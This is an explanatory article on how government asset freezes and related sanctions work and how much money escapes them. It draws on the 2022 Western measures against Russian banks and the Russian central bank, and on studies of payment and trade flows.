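# How fast state asset freezes work and how much money escapes them

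## What is an asset freeze, and what has to happen before an account is blocked?

An asset freeze is a government order that forbids anyone under that government's jurisdiction to move, pay out or otherwise deal in the property of a named target. The target, which can be a person, a company, a bank or a foreign state, still owns the property but cannot use it. Governments have frozen the money of terrorist groups, drug traffickers and weapons programmes, and after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022 they froze the assets of large Russian banks, Russian businessmen and the Russian central bank. In the United States, the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) administers these orders. Officials write the order, but private firms, mainly banks, do most of the work, because a bank's staff or software has to find the account and block it. How quickly a freeze works and how much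 money escapes depend largely on what happens between the order and the block. The same steps will largely determine whether a freeze could stop an AI agent, meaning an AI system that makes payments without a person approving each one, which is a newer question.

In the US, a freeze is called blocking, which OFAC defines as an immediate ban on every kind of transfer or dealing in the property. "Property" includes bank balances, shares, ships, land contracts and even interests that may arise only in the future. The ban covers property that is in the United States or in the possession of a US person, a term that includes the foreign branches of US companies. The target still owns the blocked property. A bank that blocks money keeps it, either in a separate account for each blocked transaction or in a pooled one, and OFAC asks only for an audit trail clear enough for the bank to later release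 the right sum to the right owner.

Newspapers also call several other measures "freezes", and some of these still let the target use their money. Following a payment is the easiest way to see the differences.

### One dollar payment, and six ways to interfere with it

Suppose a Turkish importer owes a Russian supplier $1 million. Neither the importer's bank in Istanbul nor the supplier's bank in Moscow operates in the United States, so each keeps a dollar account, called a correspondent account, at a bank in New York. US rules published in the Federal Register (2022) define a correspondent account as one that a US institution sets up for a foreign institution to receive deposits, make payments on its behalf or handle its other financial transactions.

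The importer tells the Istanbul bank to pay. That bank takes the sum from the importer's account and sends a message to New York: debit our account by $1 million and credit the Moscow bank's. The New York bank compares the names in the message with its sanctions lists, shifts $1 million from one account to the other on its own books, and notifies Moscow. The Moscow bank then credits the supplier. No dollars have gone to Russia. They were in New York at the start and they are in New York at the end, which is why an order that binds only US persons can stop a payment between a Turk and a Russian. (If the two foreign banks use different New York banks, a US clearing system carries the money between them, and more US institutions handle it on the way.)

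The messages usually travel over SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative that banks own jointly and that does not hold anyone's money. EconoFact's *SWIFT Sanction on Russia* (2022) puts its membership at about 11,000 banks and notes that SWIFT does not settle payments.

| Measure | Money the Moscow bank already has in New York | The new $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking the Moscow bank | Stays in New York, frozen | The New York bank holds it in a blocked account; neither side gets it |
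| Rejecting the payment | Unaffected | The New York bank refuses it, and Istanbul keeps its dollars |
| Immobilising reserves (if the account holder is a central bank) | Stays in New York, because the bank may not carry out any transaction with its owner | The New York bank refuses it |
| Closing the correspondent account | The owner can take it out before the deadline | New York has no account to credit |
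| Disconnecting the Moscow bank from SWIFT | Still the owner's to use, if it can get instructions through | Lawful, but the message to Moscow fails |
| Confiscation | The state becomes the owner | Unaffected, unless another measure applies |

A supplier in Moscow goes unpaid whether a bank blocks or rejects the payment, but the importer keeps access to the money only if the bank rejects it. In OFAC's example, a shipping company must keep a parcel in which a blocked person has an interest, but it sends back one that is merely forbidden. The US bank examiners' manual, the FFIEC's *Office of Foreign Assets Control*, gives a banking example from the Sudan programme, which Washington has since lifted. Two companies, neither of them on a list, use a US bank to settle payment for an export to Sudan. The bank can't legally support the trade, but no listed person has an interest in the money, so the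 bank rejects the transfer instead of blocking it. The sender still has the funds and may look for another route.

In the last week of February 2022, the United States applied a different measure to each of three Russian institutions, according to OFAC. It blocked VTB, a large state bank. It ordered US banks to close the correspondent accounts of Sberbank, an even larger state bank, within about a month. It also banned all transactions with Russia's central bank.

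Closing an account is nearly the opposite of freezing it, because the owner gets the balance back. The Sberbank directive took away the bank's future access but did not block its property. It also barred US institutions from processing transactions involving Sberbank, so a payment could not come in through another bank's New York account. The directive expressly permitted all other dealings, unless another rule forbade them.

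The central-bank measure works differently from an ordinary block. OFAC (2026) restates the rule that US persons may not take part in any transaction involving the Russian central bank, directly or indirectly. According to a law firm's summary, Kelley Drye's *General Licenses & FAQs Clarify the Scope of Russian Central Bank Sanctions*, the directive imposed no formal duty to block, only a duty to reject transactions and report them, and the rule about majority-owned companies did not apply. For a dollar balance in New York, the practical result is much the same as a block, because the bank holding it cannot pay the money to its owner or to anyone else on the owner's instructions. But the directive did not at first require US persons to report the property they held. OFAC added that duty when it rewrote the directive in May 2023, and the first reports were due on 18 June 2023 (Federal Register,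 2023), more than fifteen months after the directive took effect.

Disconnecting a bank from SWIFT affects only its messages. SWIFT says it has no authority to make sanctions decisions and, as a Belgian company, is bound by EU law. Its *Ukraine and Russia Geopolitical Issues and Sanctions Customer FAQs* (2022) describes how it disconnected the first Russian banks. SWIFT warned key stakeholders, notified the affected banks, and then announced the exact codes it would cut off and the hours in which it would do so. At the cut-off, it aborted every message still in the queue and from then on refused new messages addressed to those banks.

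Companies may still do permitted trade through a bank banned from financial messaging services if the bank is not also under an asset freeze, according to the European Commission's *Specialised financial messaging services* (2023), a set of official answers to questions about the ban. The banks may confirm payment orders by paper, fax or email. EconoFact therefore overstates the law when it describes such a ban as freezing a bank's ability to deal with the rest of the world, at least for a time. The ban also covers a listed bank's foreign branches but not its foreign subsidiaries, because a subsidiary is a separate legal person established elsewhere.

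Confiscation is the only one of these measures that transfers ownership to the state. OFAC defines blocked property as frozen, "not seized". A state that wants to keep or spend the money needs a further legal basis for taking it.

### Whose property counts

Targets hold much of their wealth through companies, and no list can name every company. OFAC therefore treats an unlisted company as blocked if blocked persons together own 50 percent or more of it, directly or through other companies.

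Suppose one blocked man owns 30 percent of a shipping firm, another owns 25 percent, and investors who are not on the sanctions list own the rest. Neither man has a majority, but together they own 55 percent, so a US bank must block the firm's account, even if the two have never met. If OFAC takes the second man off the list, the blocked share drops to 30 percent and the firm is no longer blocked. If instead the first man sells 6 percent of the firm to a cousin, the blocked share drops to 49 percent and, on paper, the firm is no longer blocked.

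EU and UK freezes can depend on control as well as ownership, so they can extend to a company in which a listed person holds only a small stake but has the right to appoint most of the board. The UK's ownership threshold is more than 50 percent, while the US threshold is 50 percent or more, and the UK does not normally add together the shares of unconnected owners. The shipping firm that OFAC's rule blocks because the two men's stakes add up to 55 percent might therefore not be frozen in the UK, unless one of them controlled it.

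The American test is easier to apply and easier to get round, and OFAC has been moving away from a purely numerical reading of it. OFAC's *Guidance on Sham Transactions and Sanctions Evasion* (2026) tells firms to look at who really benefits from property and who directs it. If the sale to the cousin was a sham, the blocked man still has an interest in the property, and it remains blocked. *The 50% Rule Is Dead; Long Live the 50% Rule*, a commentary by the law firm Jenner & Block, calls the old rule "a floor, not a ceiling". As a result, a bank can no longer rely on a share register alone to decide whether property is blocked.

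### From threat to report

A freeze passes through eight steps.

1. Public threat: a government lets it be known that it may act.
2. Decision: officials settle on the target and the measure.
3. Publication: the order, or the new entry on the list, appears.
4. Legal effect: the prohibition starts to bind.
5. Arrival: the bank loads the new list into its systems.
6. Match: the bank establishes that a customer or a payment belongs to a target.
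7. Block: the bank stops the money.
8. Report: the bank tells the authority.

Outsiders can measure the early part fairly well, because newspapers report threats and the orders give their effective dates. An order can take effect as soon as it is published. One Treasury determination of February 2022 took effect when OFAC's director posted it on the department's website, while the ban on Sberbank's accounts came with a month's notice. The website posting is the relevant publication here, since the Federal Register did not print these measures until 31 May 2022, when all of them had been in force for at least two months. The decision is harder to date because governments seldom disclose when they made it.

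There is little public information about what happens after the list reaches the bank. A US bank must report a block to OFAC within ten business days, and each September it must report the blocked property it held at the end of June. Outsiders do not normally see these reports. Even OFAC may not learn of a block until two weeks after it happened, and the date of the block does not show how long the bank had left the account open before then. Most of what is known about these delays comes from enforcement cases, in which something had gone wrong.

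Slow matching does not always let money escape, because a bank can hold a payment in transit while it checks a possible match. OFAC accepts that running screening software and studying a match take time, provided the bank does not complete the transaction first. The greater danger is an account that nobody has yet connected with the newly listed name, because its owner can keep withdrawing money.

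### Where the money escapes

Leakage is the part of the targeted value that the target can still use. The measures that could have prevented it depend heavily on when it happens.

Before designation, an owner can freely sell, give away or move his assets, and the later order does not cover anything he has genuinely transferred. If a transfer is a sham, OFAC treats him as still having an interest in the asset, but someone has to discover the sham. According to OFAC's guidance, drug traffickers have moved shares in foreign companies to offshore shell companies shortly before or after being designated.

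The law forbids transfers from an account as soon as its owner is designated, but money can still leave until the bank blocks the account. OFAC does not recognise an unauthorised transfer of blocked property that is in the United States or held by a US person, so the property remains legally blocked whoever now holds it. This rule is much less useful for cash that has since moved to a bank abroad than for a building in Miami.

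After the block, the target still has any assets the bank did not find and anything he can newly earn. OFAC describes a company under narcotics sanctions that reincorporated under another name, with new nominal owners, and kept operating. Some money also leaves under OFAC licences, which allow payments that a freeze would otherwise forbid. OFAC issued several of these alongside the February 2022 measures against Russia.

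A fast order can therefore miss most of a person's money. Suppose a man has $100 million. In the months before his listing, he put $50 million into trusts for his relatives. Another $30 million is in a bank whose government has not joined the sanctions, and the last $20 million is in New York under his own name. Even if the order takes effect within a second and the New York bank reacts within a minute, it freezes only the $20 million, and a faster bank would not freeze more. To freeze the rest, the authorities need information about who is behind the trusts, and either another government's help or leverage over the foreign bank.

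US law allows for the possibility that a bank doesn't know it is handling blocked money. When a wire passes through a US bank that is only an intermediary, and blocked persons own half of one of the companies involved, the money is blocked property even if the bank has no relationship with that company and no reason to know who owns it. But OFAC says it would not expect the bank to research the ownership and would not pursue it for letting the wire through. The money can therefore reach its recipient even though it was legally frozen immediately.

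The same thing can happen with money that never moves. OFAC listed the Russian businessman Suleiman Kerimov in April 2018. His funds had already entered the US financial system through two foreign entities he controlled, and the funds belonged to Heritage Trust, a Delaware trust with more than $1 billion in assets. OFAC issued its notice blocking the trust in June 2022. If OFAC is right that he had an interest in the trust all along, US persons had been required to block its property since the day he was listed, but the authorities took more than four years to identify that property and say so.

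## How quickly did the 2022 measures against Russia take legal effect?

When the United States blocked Russian banks, each ban applied to US persons on the day OFAC announced it. Measures that cut a bank's connections took longer. US banks had 30 days to close Sberbank's accounts, and the first SWIFT exclusion took effect two weeks after it was announced. The ban on transactions with Russia's central bank, which immobilized hundreds of billions of dollars, took two days, over a weekend.

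| Measure (2022) | Announced | Legal effect | Days elapsed | End of wind-down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US blocks VEB, a state development bank | 22 Feb | 22 Feb | 0 | 24 March (30 days) |
| US blocks Promsvyazbank | 22 Feb | 22 Feb | 0 | No wind-down |
| US blocks VTB, Otkritie and Sovcombank | 24 Feb | 24 Feb | 0 | 26 March (30 days) |
| US blocks Novikombank | 24 Feb | 24 Feb | 0 | No wind-down |
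| US orders banks to close Sberbank's correspondent accounts | 24 Feb | 26 March | 30 | Same day as legal effect |
| US, EU and Canada ban transactions with the central bank | 26 Feb | 28 Feb | 2 | No general wind-down; a US exception for energy ran to 24 June and beyond |
| EU excludes seven banks from SWIFT | 26 Feb | 12 March | 14 | None |
| US blocks Sberbank | 6 April | 6 April | 0 | 13 April (7 days) |
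| US blocks Alfa-Bank, the largest private bank | 6 April | 6 April | 0 | 6 May (30 days) |
| EU excludes Sberbank and others from SWIFT | 4 May | 14 June | 41 | None |

The US deadlines for VEB, VTB and Sberbank fell at one minute past midnight, so the last full day for winding down business with VTB was 25 March.

The zeros measure only the delay between publication and legal force. According to the Financial Times' *The New Era of Financial Warfare* (2022), Washington began planning sanctions with its allies in November 2021, when Western intelligence saw Russian forces massing near Ukraine, and President Biden publicly warned Moscow of severe sanctions over the following months. A Russian bank that believed these warnings could have moved its dollars before 22 February.

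Some Western banks didn't wait for the law either. *Global Banks Confront Unprecedented Sanctions Against Russia* (Pasquali, Vedrenne and Couvée) cites a compliance officer at the US branch of a global bank, who said the team had proposed the week before to stop processing all Russian payments.

### What a bank could do during the wind-down

The wind-down licences did not let VTB empty its accounts. According to OFAC's *Is there a wind-down period for transactions involving the Russian financial institutions*, an official answer dated the day of the order, US firms could do what was necessary to exit existing contracts, as long as no money left a blocked account at a US institution.

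Suppose a New York bank had lent VTB $10 million, held $4 million of VTB's deposits and owed VTB another $1 million under an older contract. During the 30 days, the bank could collect the loan from money VTB held elsewhere, or sell the collateral. It could pay the $1 million it owed, but only into a blocked account. It could close VTB's correspondent account, but it had to keep the $4 million frozen. It could not keep handling VTB's everyday transfers.

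Other licences issued at the same time let some money through. For 30 days, OFAC allowed US banks to reject forbidden payments involving VTB, Otkritie and Sovcombank instead of blocking them. A $1 million transfer to VTB that reached New York on 10 March could therefore go back to its sender, while the same transfer on 27 March would have ended up in a blocked account. OFAC also let brokers settle share and bond trades that customers had placed before 4 p.m. on 24 February. It expressly permitted debits to the accounts of certain blocked banks for this purpose, so money did leave those accounts.

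Sberbank had more time, because it could lawfully withdraw its balances until its accounts closed on 26 March. OFAC imposed the full block on 6 April and listed 42 Sberbank subsidiaries the same day, according to the law firm Skadden (2022). This was 41 days after the first order against Sberbank. Any dollars still in its New York correspondent accounts by then would have been there through oversight or because of a dispute, so the block mainly affected other kinds of property and future payments.

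Sberbank's own wind-down lasted only a week, while Alfa-Bank's lasted a month, probably because Sberbank had already lost its accounts under the March order. OFAC's *General License No. 22* (2022), which allowed the Sberbank wind-down, did not reopen anything that order had closed. Sberbank's American investment-banking unit had longer, until 7 June, according to Interfax's *U.S. authorities give deadline of April 13 for conclusion of operations* (2022).

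### Why governments built in delays

Energy was the main reason, because Europe was buying Russian gas and oil every day and had to pay for them through some bank. The U.S. Treasury (2022) said that it had designed the package around high energy prices and that banks could go on processing energy payments. Its energy licence covered VEB, VTB, Otkritie, Sovcombank and Sberbank, and from 28 February the central bank. McDermott's *Sanctions Update* (2022), a law firm's note, calls the licence's definition of "related to energy" expansive. The licence was first due to expire on 24 June 2022, but OFAC kept reissuing it, and only a much later version, 8L, limited it to winding such business down.

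So VTB was blocked and yet could still take part in oil and gas payments. A table of effective dates can't show that.

Western creditors and investors needed time too. An American fund that owned VTB bonds on 24 February would have had to freeze its own investment and report it, but OFAC let such funds sell to non-US buyers until 25 May. Until the same date, it also let US persons wind down derivatives and receive interest on the Russian state's own bonds. These permissions protected Americans more than Russians, although they also let buyers outside the United States get the bonds cheaply.

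The 30-day licences covered contracts already in progress. Without them, a US firm halfway through a deal with a VTB subsidiary would have had to break either the contract or the law.

Washington gave Promsvyazbank and Novikombank no such wind-down period. Both served the defence industry, and the Treasury describes Novikombank as the core bank of Rostec, the state arms group that owns it. OFAC did not explain the omission in its answer, but presumably few ordinary American firms did business with either bank. Britain was more lenient. *Wind Down of Positions Involving Various Designated Banks* (2022), a licence from the UK's Office of Financial Sanctions Implementation (OFSI), named both.

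Several large banks were not blocked in February, including Sberbank, which held about a third of all Russian bank assets and was the main lender to the Russian economy, and Gazprombank, the third-largest bank, which had close ties to the energy sector. The United States restricted only how Gazprombank, Alfa-Bank, the Russian Agricultural Bank and Credit Bank of Moscow could raise new money. US persons could not deal in shares these banks issued from 26 March, or in debt of more than 14 days' maturity issued from that date, but the banks' existing balances were not frozen.

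The EU's list of banks excluded from SWIFT followed the same logic. The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2022/345* (2022) names seven banks: Otkritie, Novikombank, Promsvyazbank, Bank Rossiya, Sovcombank, VEB and VTB. It does not include Sberbank or Gazprombank. OMFIF's *Reserves freeze sends shivers through Moscow* (2022), a commentary from a central banking research group, notes that leaving part of the Russian banking system connected allowed at least energy-related payments to settle.

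Customers of the seven banks had some time to prepare. The allies promised on 26 February to remove "selected" banks, but two days later the names were still not public. The regulation appeared on 2 March and set the cut-off for 12 March. It also banned the supply of euro banknotes to Russia from the day of publication, so the EU was able to act at once and chose to give the messaging ban ten more days. Disconnecting the banks took some of that time.

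The second exclusion was even slower. On 4 May, the European Commission proposed removing Sberbank, and the ban took effect on 14 June, more than two months after the United States blocked the bank.

### The weekend that immobilised the reserves

Officials put together the central-bank ban in about 72 hours. Before the invasion, they had focused mostly on which banks to remove from SWIFT, and the Financial Times reports that the central bank was not a priority. On Thursday 24 February, a few hours after Russian tanks crossed the border, Canada's finance minister, Chrystia Freeland, sent Washington a written plan for sanctioning the central bank. Canada's prime minister raised the idea with the other G7 leaders that day. That evening Mario Draghi, then Italy's prime minister, urged his EU colleagues to support it, arguing that Russia could otherwise spend its reserves to soften the effect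 of every other sanction. The central bank had done something similar after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, when it spent $130 billion on steadying the rouble, according to Fortune (2022).

The US Treasury secretary, Janet Yellen, worried that other countries would stop using the dollar as their main reserve currency if the United States froze a central bank's money, according to CNAS's *How America Wasted Its Most Powerful Economic Weapon* (2025), an excerpt from an article in *The Atlantic*. On Saturday the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, asked Draghi to talk to Yellen directly. The two had known each other since he ran the European Central Bank and she chaired the Federal Reserve. By the evening they had agreed.

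According to OMFIF, another reason for the choice was that Europe would not accept a SWIFT ban without exceptions, and this reluctance led to the stronger measure of freezing the reserves. The two accounts are broadly compatible, since a government that wants to keep buying gas can still freeze the seller's reserves.

The allies announced their intention on Saturday night, before the legal texts were in force. This warned the Russian central bank, and until Monday little except closed markets prevented it from moving its assets. An EU official told the Financial Times of reports that Moscow had already started placing orders, which banks would have carried out if the measures had not been ready before trading began on Monday. British Treasury officials worked through the weekend to finish their part before London opened at 7 a.m.

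The measures took legal effect almost immediately. According to the U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Prohibits Transactions with Central Bank of Russia* (2022), the EU acted on Sunday night. The legal text, the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2022/334* (2022), is dated Monday and took effect on publication. OFAC issued its directive on Monday, effective immediately. Department of Finance Canada's *Canada and G7 partners prohibit Russian Central Bank transactions* (2022) announced an immediate ban the same day.

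The same EU official said that the Russians noticed "too late". The official had good reason to present the weekend as a success, and the newspaper gives no figure for the orders Moscow placed or those that went through. But the surprise is believable, because on the Wednesday before the invasion the allies had not yet made a decision that could leak. If they had agreed on the measure in December and officials in dozens of ministries had been preparing for it, Russia might well have had weeks to react.

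### A ban on transactions instead of a block

The US directive imposed no formal duty to block, so OFAC put the central bank on its menu-based list, which is separate from the SDN List, as the Federal Register recorded that week. Joshua Kirschenbaum, a former OFAC official, told Pasquali and colleagues that the order resembled the one against Sberbank. But Sberbank had a month to withdraw its money, while the central bank had no time.

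The Treasury did not explain in its announcement why it chose this form, but the 50 percent rule is a likely reason. The directive also covered Russia's National Wealth Fund, which held the state's majority stake in Sberbank. If OFAC had blocked the fund in the ordinary way, the rule would have automatically extended the block to Sberbank, five weeks before Washington was ready for that and while the bank was still handling energy payments. The rule did not apply to a ban on transactions, so the ban did not extend to Sberbank.

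On the same Monday OFAC did block a smaller state fund, the Russian Direct Investment Fund, along with its management company. Canada similarly banned transactions with the central bank but froze the assets of the sovereign wealth funds. The EU banned transactions related to the management of the central bank's reserves and assets. National authorities may authorise a transaction only if it is strictly necessary for the financial stability of the EU or a member state.

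### Why about half the reserves were within reach

Russia's reserves stood at $643 billion, according to the Financial Times. IntelliNews' *West to sanction Russia's central bank* puts that at 17 months of imports, while economists usually regard three months as the safe minimum.

About half of Russia's $643 billion in reserves was in dollars, euros and pounds, according to CNAS. That is a little over $320 billion, close to the $300 billion that Western governments have usually quoted since. OMFIF estimated the share at the time at around two-thirds, or roughly $430 billion. Part of the difference may come from the yen and other allied currencies, which the lower figure leaves out. The allies immobilised these sums on the basis of where Russia was believed to keep its money, and the first US reporting duty came more than a year later.

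Russia had anticipated some of this and built up its reserves after 2014 as insurance against US sanctions. From 2018, its central bank sold most of its US government bonds and bought gold, yuan and euros. The gold was in Russia and access to the yuan depended on the Chinese government, so Western governments could reach neither. The euros protected Russia only if the United States acted alone, and those held in the EU became as exposed as dollars once the EU joined in.

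Russia could have moved more of its reserves out of Western reach, but they would have been harder to use. A central bank keeps reserves to buy its own currency in a panic and to pay for imports, and both require money that foreign dealers will accept the same day. According to The Conversation, Russia could have stored its wealth at home but left much of it in Western banks, where it was easy to spend. Russia would have had to sell gold before it could spend the proceeds, and few sellers outside China wanted yuan. Wally Adeyemo, the deputy Treasury secretary, told the Financial Times that the allies knew Russia could not find another convertible currency.

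A freeze could reach most of the reserves that were useful in a crisis. Speed mattered because it prevented a last-minute sale, but the result depended mostly on decisions Russia had made years earlier.

### The same names on different days

Governments did not list the same targets at the same time, and the gaps ranged from nothing to almost eight years.

| Target | Earlier listing | Later listing | Gap |
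|---|---|---|---|
| Vladimir Putin and Sergei Lavrov | US, EU and UK, 25 Feb 2022 | None | 0 days |
| VTB | US and UK, 24 Feb 2022 | None | 0 days |
| Otkritie and Sovcombank | US, 24 Feb 2022 | UK, 28 Feb 2022 | 4 days |
| Kirill Dmitriev, head of the Russian Direct Investment Fund | Canada, 24 Feb 2022 | US, 28 Feb 2022 | 4 days |
| VEB | US, 22 Feb 2022 | UK, 28 Feb 2022 | 6 days |
| Igor Sechin, head of the oil company Rosneft | US, April 2014 | EU, 28 Feb 2022 | Almost 8 years |

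The short gaps matter less than they seem to, because a London bank that learns of a US block on Thursday is unlikely to transfer the target's money out on Friday. Sechin had a much longer gap. He could not safely hold assets in the United States from 2014, but the EU did not freeze his assets for almost eight more years, so he could lawfully own and move property in the EU during that time.

The United States was usually early, though not always, as Dmitriev's listing shows. American law helps because, once the president has signed an executive order, OFAC can add names to the list without other countries' agreement, whereas an EU listing needs the agreement of all member states. British ministers at first had to build their own case against each person. In March 2022 Parliament changed the law so that they could list someone urgently if a close ally, such as the United States or the EU,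 had already done so.

Britain and the United States both listed VTB on 24 February, but their rules differed. OFSI's *General Licence INT/2022/1272278* (2022), the British wind-down permission, came the day after the listing and ran until 27 March, a day longer than the American one.

Switzerland was an exception because, in the week of the invasion, it barred its banks from opening new business with people on the EU's sanctions list but declined to freeze their existing Swiss assets. Listed Russians could keep using their Swiss accounts until Monday 28 February, when the Swiss government gave way and adopted the EU's sanctions with immediate effect.

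## Did payments stop when Russian banks were cut off?

Euro payments to and from the Russian banks that the EU removed from SWIFT fell by more than 99 percent, and most of that fall came before the ban took effect. But the Russian companies that had relied on those banks kept most of their foreign trade, so many of them must have found another way to pay.

The evidence on payments comes mainly from *The Effects of Sanctions on Russian Banks in TARGET2 Transactions Data* (Drott, Goldbach and Nitsch, 2024), which uses confidential records from TARGET2. The euro area's central banks ran this system until March 2023 to settle euro payments between banks, and it handled about 350,000 payments a day. Only banks in the European Economic Area could join directly, so a Russian bank took part through a correspondent account at a bank in Frankfurt, for example. Each bank has an identifying code that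 includes two letters for its country. The study adds up how much money each bank with the country letters RU received and sent on every business day.

The records run from 2 January 2014, before Russia occupied Crimea, to 20 March 2023. The main estimates use only the records from 2014 and from January 2021 to March 2023.

### Sanctioned banks against unsanctioned ones

The invasion frightened people away from Russian banks in general, so a simple before-and-after comparison would be misleading. *Lower TARGET2 payment flows due to EU sanctions against Russia* (Bundesbank, 2023), a short summary by the same authors, reports that euro payments also fell at Russian banks that the EU had not sanctioned. It therefore compares the sanctioned banks with those banks.

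Suppose two Russian banks each received €10 million a day before the war, and afterwards the unsanctioned one received €5 million and the sanctioned one €1 million. If the war alone would have halved both banks' business, then sanctions cut the sanctioned bank's receipts from €5 million to €1 million, or by 80 percent. Economists call this a difference-in-differences estimate. The study made this comparison for hundreds of bank codes at once, allowing for each bank's usual level of business and for anything that affected all Russian banks on a given day.

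By this method, the 2014 sanctions reduced payments to the targeted banks by 59 percent and payments from them by 50 percent. The 2022 sanctions reduced both by about 92 percent. In 2014 the targeted banks kept nearly all their partner banks but did less business with them, while in 2022 they lost almost nine in ten of their partners.

The paper also includes a stricter check that compares each pair of banks, such as VTB and a bank in Milan, with its own past.

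| EU measure | Fall in payments received | Fall in payments sent | Received, pair by pair | Sent, pair by pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 2014 measures | 59% | 50% | 42% | 34% |
| All 2022 measures | 92% | 92% | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Ban on buying the bank's securities or lending to it (2022) | 88% | 90% | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Asset freeze (2022) | 99% | 99% | 98% | 99.6% |
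| SWIFT exclusion (2022) | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.8% | 99.5% |
| Between the announcement of SWIFT exclusion and the cut-off | 99% | 99% | 99.7% | 99.5% |

Drott and colleagues describe the pair-by-pair results as only slightly weaker. That is fair for SWIFT exclusion and asset freezes, but the overall 92 percent figure, which combined very different sanctions, disappears. Alfa-Bank, for instance, came under the EU's capital-market ban in February 2022, but it stayed on SWIFT and the EU did not freeze its assets that year.

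The estimate of almost 90 percent for the capital-market ban also looks doubtful. The ban stops EU investors from buying a bank's new securities or lending to it, but it doesn't forbid payments through the bank. Something else, such as the American block on Alfa-Bank in April 2022, probably caused much of the fall. The model includes only EU measures, so it can't separate the effect of American ones.

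Other checks gave similar results. Banks were sanctioned on different dates, and some faced several measures in turn, which can distort estimates from the standard method. With two newer techniques designed for this problem, the estimated overall fall in payments sent is 91 or 92 percent. The estimates for payments received are 72 and 51 percent, and the lower one is not statistically distinguishable from zero. The overall effect on Belarusian banks was also close to zero, although SWIFT exclusion cut their payments by about 98 percent or more in both directions.

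Payments did almost stop for banks that lost SWIFT or had their assets frozen, but it is much harder to tell which measure caused this. The EU had already frozen the assets of three of the first seven excluded banks when it cut them off, and it froze those of the other four less than four weeks later. Sberbank spent five weeks off SWIFT before the EU froze its assets. Of the ten banks that lost SWIFT, only Credit Bank of Moscow and the Russian Agricultural Bank then went for months without an EU asset freeze. SWIFT exclusion had the largest effect, according to the paper, but the difference between a 99 and a 99.9 percent drop hardly matters in practice, and the pair-by-pair check reverses the order for payments sent.

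### Why payments stopped early

The figures for the days between the announcement and the cut-off are the most useful for judging how fast sanctions work. Payments had already fallen by about 99 percent in both directions (margin of error roughly 97 to 99.8 percent), although SWIFT was still delivering the banks' messages. The EU had not yet frozen the assets of VTB, Otkritie, Novikombank or Sovcombank, so EU law still allowed German banks to make ordinary trade payments through them, but few seem to have wanted to.

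Drott and colleagues do not test why, but there are some probable reasons. A bank earns a small fee on a payment and risks a large fine if it misreads the rules, which changed every few days in that fortnight. Payments also sometimes need correcting. If the German bank sends €1 million to Sovcombank on the last Friday and misspells the recipient's name, it has to fix the mistake after messages have stopped getting through. An exporter who expects the buyer's bank to be cut off from the network next week may also decide not to ship the goods.

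American law also gave a European bank with a New York branch good cause to avoid VTB from 24 February, whatever EU law allowed. Washington had blocked at least six of the seven banks before the allies announced the SWIFT exclusions, so part of the early fall in payments may have been a response to those blocks and not to the coming ban.

A target loses the use of its money sooner than the law requires if other banks stop processing its payments before a freeze, but it keeps the money by moving it out early. Suppose a Russian bank has €100 million in Frankfurt, and the Frankfurt bank stops carrying out its instructions on 1 March. The €100 million is still there when a freeze arrives in April. If the Russian bank had instead sent the money to Dubai on 1 March, the account would have been empty when the freeze arrived. Payments through the account stop in both cases, so a fall in payments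 after a cut-off does not prove that the money stayed.

Figures for payments sent help to tell the two apart. These payments collapsed after the announcement, whereas a rush by the banks to move their money out would have made them jump. The first seven banks had about ten business days before the cut-off. With a 99 percent fall over that time, they sent in total only about a tenth of what they would otherwise have sent in one day. They are therefore unlikely to have moved large balances out through TARGET2 in those two weeks.

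Russian banks may have moved money before the cutoff was announced. The estimates do not isolate the days before the announcement, when a bank that believed the warnings of sanctions would have acted. Mamonov, Pestova and Ongena (2021) found in *Crime and Punishment* that Russian banks targeted by earlier sanctions had reduced their foreign assets in anticipation.

### What the euro records miss

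TARGET2 carried only euros, and the study could identify Russian payments only by the bank codes attached to them. Its data on Russian payments therefore exclude those made in dollars or yuan, and those a Russian company made from an account at a bank in Kazakhstan. According to the Bundesbank summary, the study did not investigate evasion. *Financial Sanctions and the Global Payments Network* (Matvos and Neiman, 2026) examines banks' correspondent accounts and finds that sanctioned banks often kept some access to major currencies through longer and more fragile chains of intermediaries.

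Comparing sanctioned with unsanctioned Russian banks may also overstate the fall in payments. If a VTB customer switched to an unsanctioned Russian bank, VTB's payments fell and the other bank's rose, so the comparison counts the switch twice. To check for this, Drott and colleagues compared unsanctioned Russian banks with banks in nearby countries. They usually found no clear difference and concluded that any spillover was small. But their margins of error are wide. Relative to banks in Kazakhstan, payments to the unsanctioned Russian banks could have fallen by more than half or more than doubled.

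Comparing sanctioned and unsanctioned banks in the same country can also understate the effect of sanctions, because it leaves out any damage that all the banks shared. Matvos and Neiman found that, where sanctions grew sharply, unsanctioned banks lost Western connections too, probably because Western banks wanted to avoid risk.

### Trade fell much less than payments

A company whose bank is cut off can keep trading if it can switch to another bank. In *Financial Sanctions and Russian Trade*, Jiao and Wei measured how much the cutoffs hurt companies' trade. They used Russian customs records from 2016 and 2017, which named the bank behind each shipment, to assign each company's trade with each country to the bank it had mainly used in 2017. They then compared trade from 2020 to 2023 between customers of different banks, for the same product, country and month. For example, if VTB's customers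 bought fewer German pumps in May 2022 than customers of banks still on SWIFT, Jiao and Wei would attribute the gap to VTB's exclusion.

Before Russian banks were cut off, switching banks looked difficult. In nearly 90 percent of company-country pairs, the company used only one bank, and most kept the same main bank from one year to the next.

| Event | Imports from the West | Imports from elsewhere | Exports to the West | Exports to elsewhere |
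|---|---|---|---|---|
| First SWIFT exclusions, March 2022 | −24% | −8% | −19% | No change |
| Second SWIFT exclusions, June 2022 | −37% | +6% | −17% | −7% |
| Withdrawal of Western banks from Russia | −49% | −27% | −23% | −13% |

Across all countries, the first round of exclusions cut imports by the affected banks' customers by 16 percent, and the second round cut them by 17 percent. Payments through the banks had fallen by more than 99 percent. The two studies measure different things, but a gap that large is hard to explain unless most of the companies changed banks or currencies. Jiao and Wei could not observe these changes because their bank data end in 2017. They still count a company that left VTB in 2019 as a VTB customer, so they probably underestimate the damage.

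The companies that suffered tended to stop importing altogether. After the second round, the number of importers in the affected groups fell by 13 percent, while the remaining importers bought only about 1.5 percent less.

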